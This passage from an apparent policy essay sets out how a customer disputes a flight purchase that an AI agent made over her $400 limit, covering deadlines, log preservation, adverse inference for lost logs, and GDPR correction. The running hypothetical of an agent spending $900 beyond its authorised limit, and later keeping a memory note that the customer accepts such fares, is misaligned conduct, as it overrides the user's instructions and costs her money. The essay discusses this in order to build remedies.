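| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, day 0 | she tells her bank and the agent's provider that her limit was $400 | current rule for banks; suggestion for providers |
| Hold, day 0 | she withholds the disputed amount, or her bank later gives provisional credit | current rule, but it may not cover an agent's overspending |
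| Preservation, day 1 | the provider stops deleting anything about the purchase | current US rule if a lawsuit is likely; otherwise a suggestion |
| Handover, day 10 | the provider sends her the log and sends her bank a shorter version | EU law allows a month; the rest is a suggestion |
| Comparison, day 15 | a reviewer compares the log with the airline's order and the bank's record | the literature proposes comparing independent logs; the deadline is a suggestion |
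| Missing log, day 15 | the reviewer accepts her account of what the log would have shown, if it is plausible | suggestion, with partial models in current law |
| Decision, day 20 | she gets written reasons and the evidence | current rule for US debit cards if the bank rejects her claim; suggestion for providers |
| Correction, day 25 | the provider corrects the record and tells everyone who received it | current EU rule for personal data; the deadline is a suggestion |

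The ten-day handover matches the usual deadline for provisional credit on a US debit card. Without a deadline, the bank would probably decide the case from the payment record alone. The reviewer should not work for the provider, since the provider may have to pay the refund. A bank employee could review the log if it arrived in a readable form, with the limit and the price at the top.

If the provider can't produce the log, someone still has to bear the loss. Courts have long held missing evidence against the party that should have produced it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Similarly, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective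 if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. If evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it for an expected lawsuit, they can repair the harm. But they may presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. This requirement protects a company whose server failed, but it does little for customers, who can rarely prove why a log disappeared.

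In the email example, a server's log for one hour disappears during a storage move. Zhao argues that an auditor should report the case as undecidable, because an approval may have existed, and treat the lost log as a separate failure. That describes the evidence correctly, but a bank can't leave $900 undecided, so one side has to bear the burden of proof. Resolving the doubt against the provider decides who pays without claiming that the agent definitely broke the limit.

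The inference would cost a careful provider very little. The provider in the earlier examples faced 10,500 claims a year at $500 each. If it lost one log in 1,000, it would lack evidence in about ten disputes and pay roughly $5,000. If it lost half its logs, it would pay about $2.6 million. Customers usually can't tell which logs are missing, so dishonest ones would find it hard to exploit the rule.

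Customers could easily exploit an inference against whoever failed to keep a log if they knew when the provider deletes its logs. If the provider deletes them after six months, a customer might wait until month seven and then claim that her limit had been $400. The retention period should therefore be at least as long as the dispute period, and the inference should end when both have expired. It should also apply only to whoever had the duty to keep the log, and only to facts the log would have contained. If a man running free software on his laptop deletes his own log, his bank shouldn't have to accept his version. If the provider's log is missing but the airline's signed order shows a price of $390, the customer can't use the missing log to claim that she paid $900.

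Correcting a log designed never to change is awkward because deleting the wrong entry would break the chain of entries. Blackburn and colleagues propose sealing the record of each payment and adding any later dispute as a linked supplement. This preserves the history, but a company that received only the original record would still have the error. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name the recipients if the person asks.

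The provider should also check the AI agent's memory. After the purchase, the agent may have stored a note that this customer accepts fares of around $900. If the provider refunds the ticket but leaves the note in place, the agent may use it the next time she asks for a flight.
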